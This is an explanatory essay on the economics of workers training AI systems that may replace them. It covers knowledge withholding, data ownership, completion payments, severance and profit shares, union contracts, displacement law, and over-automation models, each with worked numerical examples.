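In Cullen and colleagues' two-period model, withholding knowledge can be sensible for a worker yet still wasteful, because the AI system learns in the first period and the worker and employer bargain again in the second. The employer also cannot write a contract for knowledge it does not know the worker has.

In an invented example, a single worker can produce 100 in each period, gets half of any surplus, and has an outside option of zero, as in the model. A system trained on everything she knows would bring in 60 without her. She can hide up to half of her knowledge without effort, but hiding half reduces her first-period output to 50, and the system then learns enough to bring in only 30.

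| | First wage | Second wage | Worker's total | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| She shares everything, unaware of the AI | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| She knows, and hides half | 40 | 35 | 75 | 75 |
| She knows, and can bind herself to share everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

If the worker hides half, she protects 15 of her second wage, but she and her employer lose 50 of output. Her first wage is half of what she produces in that period, plus the later pay she gives up by letting the system learn. That wage is 25 + 15 = 40 if she hides half, and 50 + 30 = 80 if she can promise to share everything.

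Both sides would therefore gain from such a promise, but nobody can check it, because only she knows what she has left out. The employer could instead promise not to train AI on her work, which would bring back the first row if she believed it. Cullen and colleagues prove that if workers can hide everything at no cost, and the system could never outperform them, firm-owned AI leaves both the firm and every worker worse off than they would be with no AI.

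The up-front payment also disappears if a colleague's records are just as useful. The employer will then have the system whether or not it hires this worker, so it has no reason to pay her for teaching it. She earns 50 and then 20, even though she knows what is happening. She would gain nothing by hiding her knowledge, because the system can learn the same things from the colleague.

If the colleague also hides what she knows, hiding knowledge is worthwhile again. It works best when nearly everyone does it, which is why the operators in Roy's shop cared so much about the one who worked too fast.

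### Selling the records separately or together

In most workplaces, the employer controls workers' records. One alternative is *individual ownership*, where each worker can refuse to let the employer train AI on her records or can agree on a price. In the model, workers then stop hiding what they know, because better records can only help them in later bargaining. But they may be paid very little for them.

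Suppose two analysts have interchangeable records, and a system trained on either set is worth 100 to their employer. Each analyst negotiates assuming the other will sell. Because a second set would add nothing to the system, both analysts end up with nothing, and the employer keeps the whole 100.

Under *collective ownership*, they sell both sets together or not at all. Without a deal there is no system, so the full 100 depends on their agreement. With half of the bargaining power, they get 50, or 25 each.

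Their separate deals would not necessarily be so bad if both could hold out. But the employer could offer one of them 20 to sign first and would then not need the other, so each has a reason to accept before her colleague does.

Real records seldom overlap completely. If each analyst's records would add 30 to the value of a system trained on the other's, selling separately would bring them 15 each, or 30 in total, while selling together would still bring them 50. The gap closes only when each set of records adds as much to a system already trained on the other set as it would add alone.

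Each worker sells her own records cheaply, and the sale also strengthens the employer's position against everyone else. Cullen and colleagues prove that when at least three equally skilled workers have interchangeable records, individual ownership of those records leaves all of them worse off than if AI did not exist. This is true even if the workers have all the bargaining power, because the employer could replace any one of them with a system trained on the others' records.

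Workers nevertheless prefer individual ownership. In the 2025 survey, about 64 per cent of respondents liked the idea, compared with 46 per cent each for collective ownership and a ban on using work data to develop AI. But only about a tenth would have accepted a pay cut of 10 per cent or more in return for it. Workers who have never thought about selling their records may prefer individual ownership because they imagine being the only seller.

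Collective ownership has problems that the model leaves out. A top performer's records may be worth far more than a beginner's, and the two will disagree about how to split the money. The group must also control records that the employer can't easily replace. If the employer already has ten years of case files, or can hire former analysts from other companies, the group can't stop it from building a system by refusing to sell this year's files.

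The idea of bargaining collectively over data is older than generative AI. In 2018, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* argued that companies treat the data people produce online as a free resource, and suggested a "data labor movement" as one possible counterweight to the largest buyers. Some employees have an advantage over internet users because they already have a union that negotiates for them.

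Any ownership rule also needs a way to find and remove a worker's contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who corrects an AI reply by adding a hardship exception. The correction is first logged under her name. A quality team may then turn it into a model answer, a developer may use it to adjust the system, and a later system may copy the behaviour. Her contribution gets harder to identify at each step, and once it has altered a trained model, no dependable method can remove it alone.

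A right to withdraw her records is therefore worth much more before training than after. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed what as the work is done, keeping reusable methods separate from confidential material, and preparing a procedure for when someone leaves. A union could ask for contributions to be recorded even if it has not decided who should own the records, because otherwise there may be nothing to divide later.

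### Why dismissal is a weak threat

An employer's usual answer to a worker who holds back is to threaten her job. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, show why this works badly when doing the work well also ends the job. In their model, a worker can do one of three things:

- She can shirk, which saves her effort but produces nothing and teaches the system nothing.
- She can cooperate, which produces output and trains the system.
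- She can obstruct, which produces just as much output but leaves the system little to learn from. She might deal with customers on unrecorded channels, for example, or leave unusual cases unlabelled.

Suppose the effort of working is as bad for a worker as losing 20 a year, and her employer takes two years on average to catch someone who shirks. A shirker then loses her job at a rate of 0.5 a year. For working to be better than shirking, keeping the job must be worth at least 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 more to her than losing it. This 40 is her total worker rent over the time she expects to keep the job.

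Now the employer wants her to train a system, which would take four years on average if she cooperates. Cooperating ends her job at a rate of 0.25 a year, and shirking avoids that. Shirking therefore raises her risk of losing the job by only 0.25 a year instead of 0.5, and the job must be worth 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 to keep her working. In general, her rent has to be at least

c ÷ (s − t)

where c is her yearly cost of effort, s is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers and t is the rate at which cooperation completes the system. If the training took only two and a half years, t would be 0.4 and the rent would have to be 200. In this model, a worker hired to build her own replacement gains from it, because the employer has to make the job more attractive while it lasts.

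Higher pay does not prevent obstruction, though. Suppose the employer needs five years on average to catch a worker who obstructs. If cooperating would end her job in four years, she keeps it longer by obstructing. A raise only gives her more reason to keep the job, so the employer has to slow the training to five years or get better at spotting obstruction. If the training takes five years, her rent is about 67.

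Employers that pay only a wage may therefore choose to train a system more slowly than the technology allows. If training is fast, some will hire nobody and never automate the work, because the necessary wage is more than the job is worth. If training is slow, it can make sense to create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because she is also training a system the employer will own.

A *completion payment*, a sum promised to the worker for successfully training the system that replaces her, can remove her incentive to obstruct the training. In the example, a payment of 40 exactly makes up for the job she loses when the system is finished, while getting caught shirking still costs her 40. The employer can then train the system as fast as possible.

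The completion payment can be worse for her than a higher wage. Her job was worth 67 with wages alone, but it is worth 40 with the completion payment, the same as without AI. A worker who is offered a completion payment in place of a raise during training therefore has reason to compare the two sums before accepting. A worker already in the job on a fixed salary, with no such raise, is clearly better off with the completion payment than without it.

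Gans and Landry describe what happens to pay during training, while Cullen and colleagues concentrate on what happens afterwards. Gans and Landry note that a single project could raise pay during training and then lower it for the workers who remain.

### How large a completion payment should be

A completion payment of 371 would cover the analyst's ten-year loss, in today's money, if her outside option stays at 80. If other insurers install the same system and her outside option falls to 60, her loss is 525, and the payment would be 154 too low. This shortfall does not arise in Gans and Landry's model, which sets the value of life after the job at zero with or without AI.

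Her employer may be unable to pay the difference. It makes 72 a year from her position now and would make 130 from the system alone. The extra 58 a year is worth about 448 over ten years, so the employer could pay her 371 and still gain 77, but it would lose money if it paid her 525.

Together, the worker and her employer produce 200 a year. If they part, the AI system brings in 130 and she earns 80 elsewhere, for a total of 210, which is 10 a year more to share. If she can earn only 60 elsewhere, the total is 190, and no payment could leave both of them better off than they are now.

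The employer might then prefer to keep her and pay her less. With a fallback of 130 and an outside option of 60, the wage formula puts her pay at 64, half of what she earned before. A completion payment that depends on redundancy would give her nothing, even though the system she trained would be the main reason for the pay cut. She should ask for the payment to be due when the system works, whether or not she keeps her job.

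She could also ask for a second payment if her employer or its software supplier sells the system to other insurers, since that is the event most likely to reduce what she could earn elsewhere. If other insurers were going to buy a similar system anyway, her help did not cause that part of the loss, and her employer will reasonably refuse to cover it.

The payment would also be smaller if the employer could finish the system without her. If that would take three years, but the employer could finish at once with her help, helping would cost her only three years of rent, worth about 131. She may still want 371, but the employer has no reason to offer that much because it can wait.

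Any such promise has to be credible. Gans and Landry point out that an employer gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. If the analyst thinks there is an even chance her employer will pay, a promise of 371 is worth about 186 to her.

A contract can reduce this risk by defining completion. It might define the system as complete when it settles 70 per cent of ordinary claims for three months without a person correcting it. It should also specify who measures this, and what she receives if the employer cancels the project, changes the target or dismisses her beforehand. Putting the money in an account that neither side controls would protect her if the employer ran out of cash. A fixed sum for an agreed result is easier to enforce than a share based on how much the system learned from her, because her contribution may be impossible to measure.

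### Which tasks are safer to teach

A worker may have some choice about which parts of her job she teaches an AI. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) study a worker who can train an "AI twin", a system that imitates how she works. They classify tasks by how easily a non-expert can check the result and how easily a person can improve what the AI produces. In their model, the worker's interests are most aligned with training the twin when results are easy to check but hard to improve.

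This is surprising because such work seems easy to hand over to a machine. It happens because the employer, as in the model of Fahn and colleagues, sees only results and has to pay a bonus large enough to make effort worthwhile. Suppose effort costs the worker 20 and raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 90 per cent. The bonus must then be at least 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. With a bonus of 50, a worker who makes the effort gains 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25 on average.

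After she trains the twin, the chance of a good result rises to 95 per cent with her effort and 70 per cent without it. The bonus then has to rise to 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80, which gives her an average gain of 56. She benefits because training improves the twin's results more when it works alone than when it works with her, which makes it harder for the employer to tell effort from luck.

If the twin's work is easy to edit, training the twin also lowers her own cost of effort. If that cost falls to 5, the bonus falls to 20 and her gain to 14, less than before she trained it. So in this model she does better with tasks where the twin's work is hard to edit.

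Her gain also depends on whether the employer still wants her effort. With the trained twin, her effort raises the chance of a good result by 25 percentage points. If the effort is as bad for her as losing 20 in pay, the employer has to pay her 76 in bonuses on average to get it. The employer keeps doing so if a good result is worth 400 more than a bad one, because her effort then adds 100 on average. If the difference is only 200, her effort adds 50, and the employer uses the twin without her.

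The result is useful mainly for high-stakes work, where a small rise in the chance of success is worth a lot. In the ordinary bargaining formula, a system that performs better without the worker just raises the employer's fallback and lowers the worker's wage. Wu and Sundararajan give art as one example of work that is easy to check and hard to edit, and they note that people without artistic skill adopted AI quickly, putting professional artists at risk.

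The warning about short-sighted workers applies more widely. Training a twin often saves the most time or effort now on the tasks where the twin is most likely to displace the worker later. Someone who judges an AI tool only by how much easier it makes this month's work may train it much further than she would if she thought about next year.

Teaching the system can also bring lasting benefits. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans in which seeing AI as a way to learn something useful for their careers predicted whether people adopted it better than its effect on their current productivity did. Learning to build and test AI systems could improve the analyst's outside option, but a year of labelling old claims would probably help much less.

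### How much one refusal achieves

Suppose the analyst's employer expects to finish the system in two years with her help. If she cooperates, she keeps her rent of 48 a year for two years, worth about 89 today. If she refuses, isn't dismissed, and delays the system by a year, she keeps her rent for three years, worth about 131 today. Refusing therefore has the higher expected payoff unless she thinks the chance of immediate dismissal is more than about one in three.

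The threat is weak because she expects to lose the job anyway. But the calculation assumes her refusal delays the system by a full year, which is plausible only if she is one of very few people who could teach it. If nine colleagues do the same work, her refusal might delay it by a month. The extra month is worth less than 4, and even a 4 per cent chance of dismissal would cancel it out. If she is dismissed for misconduct, she can also lose her redundancy pay and a good reference.

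Some employers clearly need their experts. The investment firm Bridgewater found that general AI models were right only about half the time when picking out relevant information from news and financial documents, and better prompts did not help. A smaller model that its own experts helped to train was about 85 per cent accurate, according to The Straits Times. Ford rehired veteran engineers to improve automated quality systems that were performing badly. O'Connor concludes that workers whose knowledge is hard to write down may soon have more bargaining power than they expect.

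Software developers had less of this protection because public forums held vast numbers of coding examples and computers could test the results, so AI companies did not need any particular employer's programmers to cooperate. In other fields, AI companies can hire former employees or freelance experts, and general models keep improving. What outsiders cannot supply is mostly the analyst's knowledge of her own company. Her employer may decide that it can manage without that knowledge and accept a few more mistakes.

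A worker can gauge how much her employer depends on her by finding out who else it has asked to help train the AI. If the project team keeps asking her questions that nobody else can answer, she has knowledge she can bargain with. If the team has years of records and other colleagues willing to help, she would probably do better to join those colleagues in negotiating terms than to refuse alone.

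### The employer's case for cooperation

Employers have good arguments too. The analyst learned much of what she knows on paid time, from colleagues and the company's customers. Ekelhart and colleagues describe the know-how in workplace AI systems as jointly produced, and recognise that the organisation has real interests in it. An employer also pays for the training project and bears the loss if it fails.

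Colleagues and customers can lose when experts withhold what they know. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, new agents improved much faster with an assistant trained on past chats. A worker who keeps a useful method out of the records also keeps it from struggling colleagues. If a rival insurer builds a better system, the whole company may lose business, and an analyst who withheld her methods to protect her job could lose it anyway.

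These arguments are good reasons to share know-how, but they do not show who should get the gains. They are more convincing when the employer explains what will happen to the people who help. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises companies to discuss career concerns directly and to give staff meaningful control over how AI uses their work data. Employers benefit from doing this because the experts with the most valuable knowledge may also have the most to lose by sharing it.

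If the analyst wants better terms, she should ask for them openly before the training starts instead of quietly leaving things out. Employees generally have to follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and a manager who discovers deliberate gaps in her records may treat them as misconduct. American labour law protects many private-sector employees who raise such demands together, but generally not those who deliberately slow down while collecting full pay. Feeding the system false information is even riskier, because it could lead to a customer's valid claim being refused.

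## Securing income that outlasts the role

If the analyst asks for terms before the training starts, she has to choose which ones. A completion payment covers only one project. Other claims pay out after different events, and any of those claims can end up worthless.

| Claim | When it pays | Who bears most of the risk | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and options | The company pays dividends or its value rises | Worker | The job ends before the shares are hers, or the price falls |
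| Profit share | Profit passes an agreed level | Worker | There is no profit, or the payments stop when she leaves |
| Royalty or licence fee | Someone uses her work | Worker | Nobody can count the uses |
| Severance | The employer ends the job | Employer | The employer cuts her pay instead, or goes bankrupt |
| Guaranteed redeployment | Her job closes and another is open | Employer | The only vacancies pay far less |
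| Notice | The employer plans a layoff | Employer | The layoff is too small for the law to cover |

Employers usually hand over shares in stages, a process called *vesting*. Under a common American schedule, a worker gets nothing if she leaves within a year and the full grant only after four. If the analyst has a grant worth 80 and her job ends after two years, she keeps about 40, unless her contract lets all the shares vest if she is made redundant. Options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, often lapse three months after the job ends, so she may have to find the money to buy the shares soon after her salary stops.

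Shares tend to gain value when automation succeeds, which is when she would lose her job, but few workers own enough of them to offset the loss. If the new system raised the share price by 10 per cent, she would need $3.7 million of shares to make up her ten-year loss of $371,000.

A profit share depends on how profit is defined. The company can charge a project for head-office costs, or record the gains in another subsidiary, until little is left to share. Workers need a share based on a figure that outside accountants check, and a clause that continues the payments after they leave.

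Royalties suit work whose uses can be counted, such as an actor's voice in an advertisement. They don't suit the analyst's habit of phoning one broker, because nobody can count how often a model uses it. She could instead license a separate set of recorded demonstrations for a yearly fee, but she would have to agree the arrangement before making them, because her employer normally owns what she produces for her job.

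Severance is simpler, since the employer owes a known sum whether or not the AI works. As with a completion payment, the clause should also apply if the employer makes a large cut to the worker's pay.

A guaranteed transfer can be worth more than a typical severance offer. If the company moved her to a job paying 110, she would lose 18 a year instead of 48, and her ten-year loss would fall from 371 to 139. She should ask for a minimum salary in the new post, and for severance if no such job exists, since small employers may not have one. Two months' notice preserves only about 8 of her rent. It helps mainly by letting her look for work while she still has a job and letting her union negotiate before the layoffs.

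### A fixed sum or a share of the profit

Suppose the company offers her either a severance payment of 200 or 1 per cent of the new system's profit for ten years, whether or not she still works there. If the system succeeds, it will earn a profit of 4,000 a year, and her share will be 40 a year, worth 309 today at 5 per cent interest.

| What happens | Severance | Profit share | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
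| The system works and her job ends | 200 | 309 | 254 |
| The company dismisses her, then the system fails | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| The system fails and she keeps her job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome in the last row does her no harm, because she still has her salary. Her choice therefore depends on how likely the system is to work if the company dismisses her. The profit share has the higher expected value only if that chance is above about 65 per cent, and the Commonwealth Bank's reversal shows that employers sometimes cut jobs before they know whether the system works.

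The 65 per cent threshold rests on assumptions that favour the profit share. If she discounts the uncertain payments at 10 per cent instead of 5, the chance of the system working has to be above 81 per cent. If the company charges 2,500 a year in overheads to the system, her share drops to 15 a year, worth 116, which is less than the severance even if the system is certain to work.

The analyst has only one job and can't spread her risk over many projects as an insurer can, so she would do well to secure a fixed sum first and treat any profit share as an extra. Someone with large savings and a good outside option can take more risk.

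### What unions have won

Few workers can get such terms alone. The unions that have won them could each withhold something their employers badly needed.

American screen actors can refuse to perform, and they can also refuse some uses of a *digital replica*, a computer-made copy of their voice or likeness. Their current film and television contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and 91.4 per cent of those voting approved it, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the AI terms. A producer that uses a replica it did not make must pay at least a performer's daily rate. It must also pay *residuals*, the fees actors earn when a production is shown again, wherever a human performance would have earned them.

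Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if its use requires the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. If studios could keep filming with replicas, a strike would cost them much less, and actors would have less leverage to keep the other clauses in the next negotiation.

The rules on wholly artificial characters are less strict. Producers say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", which is open to dispute. If they break their commitments, though, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's pay.

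Actors have weaker protection when their performances are used to train AI. A producer that sells an outside company the right to train a public AI system on filmed performances has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, but it does not have to pay the actors. The union's 2025 contract for advertisements is stronger. According to SAG-AFTRA, advertisers need consent to train AI on performers' data, and they must pay one and a half times the normal session fee to use a replica, plus the usual fees for showing the advertisement. DLA Piper (2025) adds that an advertiser that uses an artificial performer alongside a human one also owes one and a half session fees, which removes much of the saving.

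The screenwriters' contract, which runs until May 2030, has a similar gap. The writers' union, the WGA, calculates that residuals for a one-hour episode of a big-budget Netflix series now come to $89,370 over three years, with no further work from the writer. If a studio licenses the same script to train a commercial AI system, it must tell the union and discuss the licence on request, but the contract sets no fee. Writers kept their 2023 protections. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says these require studios to disclose AI-written material and ban them from forcing writers to use AI.

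Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts can close the ports, and did so for three days in October 2024. Nearly 99 per cent later approved the resulting contract, according to *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025). USMX's *Master Contract*, which lasts until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals, defined as "devoid of human interaction". An employer that wants other new technology must first agree staffing and job protections with the union. If local talks fail after 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator. A terminal that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union can withhold labour.

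The same contract also includes an older idea that is more interesting for AI, royalties on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. Shipping containers did away with much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo by hand, and shipping companies have paid such royalties since 1960. Two royalties of $1 a ton each now top up dockworkers' wages, and two more, totalling $2.50 a ton, go to their health plan. A ship carrying 50,000 tons of such cargo therefore generates $100,000 for wages and $125,000 for health care.

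This may be the best existing model for a royalty on automated work. The payment rises with use of the technology, and nobody has to prove whose skill it replaced. It has two weaknesses that a negotiator could avoid. Nobody linked the 1960 dollar to inflation, so it has lost about nine-tenths of its value. The health plan covers retired dockworkers, but the wage payments go to the eligible workforce, so they do little for someone who has lost the job altogether.

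The West Coast dockworkers' union made a different bargain, agreeing to let terminals automate from 2008 in return for better benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), an employers' account. The contract also includes a pay guarantee and training. Fortune (2024) reports that automated vehicles have since eliminated hundreds of jobs in California's ports. Existing members may still have benefited, but the people who lost most are probably those who would have become dockworkers later and had no vote on the agreement.

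Chip workers at Samsung, the world's largest memory-chip maker, won a share of profits by threatening an 18-day strike during a shortage. They modelled their demand on a rival, SK Hynix, which gives its staff 10 per cent of its annual operating profit, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Samsung's workers approved their deal in May 2026. Sobhan's *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (2026) puts this year's bonus at roughly $370,000 for each of about 78,000 employees.

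Under the deal, Samsung puts 10.5 per cent of its chip division's earnings into a bonus pool each year for ten years, with no cap. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years* (2026) reports that Samsung pays the bonus in shares, and that workers can sell a third at once, a third after one year and a third after two. For the bonus to be paid, the division must earn more than 200 trillion won ($132 billion) a year until 2028, and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035, according to the Miami Herald.

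That threshold leaves the workers with a lot of risk. Just above 200 trillion won, the pool would be 21 trillion, or an average of about $178,000 per worker, but at 199 trillion it would be zero. The memory chip business is cyclical, so payments in the later years are far from certain. Because this is a staff bonus, a worker who loses her job would keep the shares she already has but could not count on later payments.

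The deal also divided the workforce. Staff in some other parts of the company got shares worth 6 million won, about $4,000. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support easing strike fears* reports that 80.6 per cent of voters in the union centred on the chip division approved the deal, compared with 21.1 per cent in a union with more members who make finished products. If automation raises profits in one department and removes jobs in another, a bonus tied to each department's profit would go to staff in the first department instead of the workers who lost their jobs.

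### What the law adds

In the United States, the law mostly gives workers time and information. The federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs or owe up to 60 days' back pay. It doesn't require them to pay severance or say whether AI was the cause. New Jersey, unusually, requires severance in large layoffs, at a week's pay for each year of service. With fifteen years' service, the analyst would get 37, a tenth of her ten-year loss.

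California went further on disclosure when SB 951 became law on 30 September (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must give details, including which job functions the technology will take over. The state will publish quarterly summaries. Under California's usual timetable for new laws, the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

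Legislators removed a provision that would have given displaced workers at larger firms the first chance at other jobs with the same employer. They also removed a requirement that employers report when they stopped hiring because of AI, which is how most displacement seems to happen. However, the final law covers more layoffs than a June draft described by Thomson Reuters (2026), which applied only to layoffs caused wholly by automation. An employer could almost always have avoided that draft's requirements by naming a second cause.

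Employers may still avoid attributing layoffs to automation. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notice form in 2025, and hardly any employers ticked the box in the first year. A U.S. Senate bill introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, but it gives workers no rights today.

Under an EU directive, an employer planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives before deciding, with a view to reaching agreement, though it can go ahead if they disagree. Consultation can still help workers by delaying changes. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them before it finished consulting workers' representatives.

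German works councils have more power over money. In companies with more than 20 employees, the council can insist on a *social plan*, a binding agreement to compensate staff harmed by a major change such as a large layoff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board sets the terms. The council cannot veto the change. A common rule of thumb is half a month's pay for each year of service, which would give the analyst 80, more than twice New Jersey's minimum but less than a quarter of her loss.

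Arbitrators and judges in China have gone further and questioned the dismissal itself. An employer there can dismiss a worker if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and they cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data collector whose employer had switched to AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, so the dismissal was unlawful. A Hangzhou court took a similar view in a case, publicised in 2026, of a worker who had refused a transfer at much lower pay.

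Workers who are unlawfully dismissed in China are generally owed double the usual compensation of a month's pay per year of service. The rulings do not ban automation, and lower courts there do not set binding precedents. But the rulings make employers bear the cost of their own technological choices, and they give workers a reason to refuse a poor transfer offer.

### Why firms may automate more than suits them

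Employers may not voluntarily share the gains from automation, even though workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but when that worker spends less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

In a hypothetical industry of ten equal firms, a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same job for 30, so replacing a worker saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who are displaced recover 30 per cent of the income they lost. Each displacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by 35, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only 3.5 of that.

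Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of installing AI rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next job is no longer worth the trouble:

Acting alone: (70 − 3.5) ÷ 100 = 66.5 per cent of jobs

Acting together: (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35 per cent of jobs

If every firm automated 35 per cent of its jobs, each would gain 6.1 for every job it started with. At 66.5 per cent, each gains only 1.2, and workers lose nearly twice as much income. The firms cannot solve this by talking it over, because each does better by automating 66.5 per cent of its jobs whatever the others do. The problem gets worse with more competitors, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

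The same arithmetic explains why each firm's best profit-sharing rate is zero. If a firm gives its workers an extra 1 of profit, they spend 0.5 on the industry's products, and the firm gets back only a tenth of that, 0.05. This result applies only to profit-sharing meant to create customers. Employers may also share profits to keep good staff or, as at Samsung, to avoid a strike. Workers will probably need bargaining power or a law to get a profit share.

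In the model, some claims slow automation much more than others. If a law forced all ten firms to give workers their entire profit, the firms would still automate 63.6 per cent of jobs. Severance of just 20 per displaced worker would cut that to 47.5 per cent, because it makes each replacement more expensive. A tax of 31.5 on each automated job would cut it to 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax of this kind fully solves the problem.

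The result depends heavily on how much displaced workers used to spend in the industry. Insurance staff spend less than half of their income on insurance. If they spend 2 per cent, each lost job reduces the industry's sales by 1.4, and the two rates are nearly equal at 69.9 and 68.6 per cent. The trap is serious only if many industries automate at once and each loses customers who worked in the others.

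The model also assumes that displaced workers end up poorer. Past job losses support that assumption, but if people moved to better-paid work, its result would reverse and firms would automate too little. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the gap narrows if they do. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates to revive spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if people find new work quickly. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs.

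### Income that does not come through an employer

Contracts don't help graduates whom nobody hired, or staff at a company that a rival's AI drives out of business. Public transfers and public ownership can help both groups. Alaska has run a small version of this approach for decades. The state invests part of its oil income in a fund and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

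Replacing a salary this way would take far more capital. A fund earning 4 per cent a year needs $300,000 to pay one person $12,000 a year. Paying that to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would take about $80 trillion. A government could start sooner by paying transfers out of taxes, but the payments would then depend on each year's politics. Even in Alaska, the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016.

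Claims on employers can also discourage automation that would make nearly everyone better off. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) points to farming, which once employed at least 80 per cent of American workers and now employs less than 2 per cent. Real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, partly because machines made food so cheap. On this argument, automation is bad for workers when the machine is only slightly better than the people it replaces, because they lose their jobs and prices hardly fall.

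That distinction favours severance over a ban. Severance of 371 would stop the insurer from adopting a system that saves it 300 over ten years, but not one that saves 3,000. The dockworkers' rule against full automation would stop both. However, an employer that would owe 371 for closing a job may hesitate to create it, which is a good reason to let the sum build up with years of service.

A basic income or a public fund leaves the cost of replacing a worker unchanged. *The AI Layoff Trap* treats this as a drawback of a basic income, because firms keep automating too much, but anyone who thinks most automation is useful will see it as an advantage. The choice between these transfers and a tax on automation depends largely on how quickly displaced workers find decent jobs. Transfers are the better tool if they find them quickly. Otherwise, there is a stronger case for a tax on automation that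 pays for their support.

If AI could eventually do all work, most of what a contract entitles workers to would run out. Severance is paid once, and redeployment requires another job to move to. People would then need to own some of the machines or receive transfers from those who do.

Because the analyst cannot wait for a public fund, she can build a small private one. If she puts 10 a year from her present salary into a broad share fund that returns 5 per cent a year, she will have 126 after ten years, about a third of what losing her job would cost. A broad fund also suits her better than her employer's shares, because it includes companies that may profit if every insurer buys the same system.
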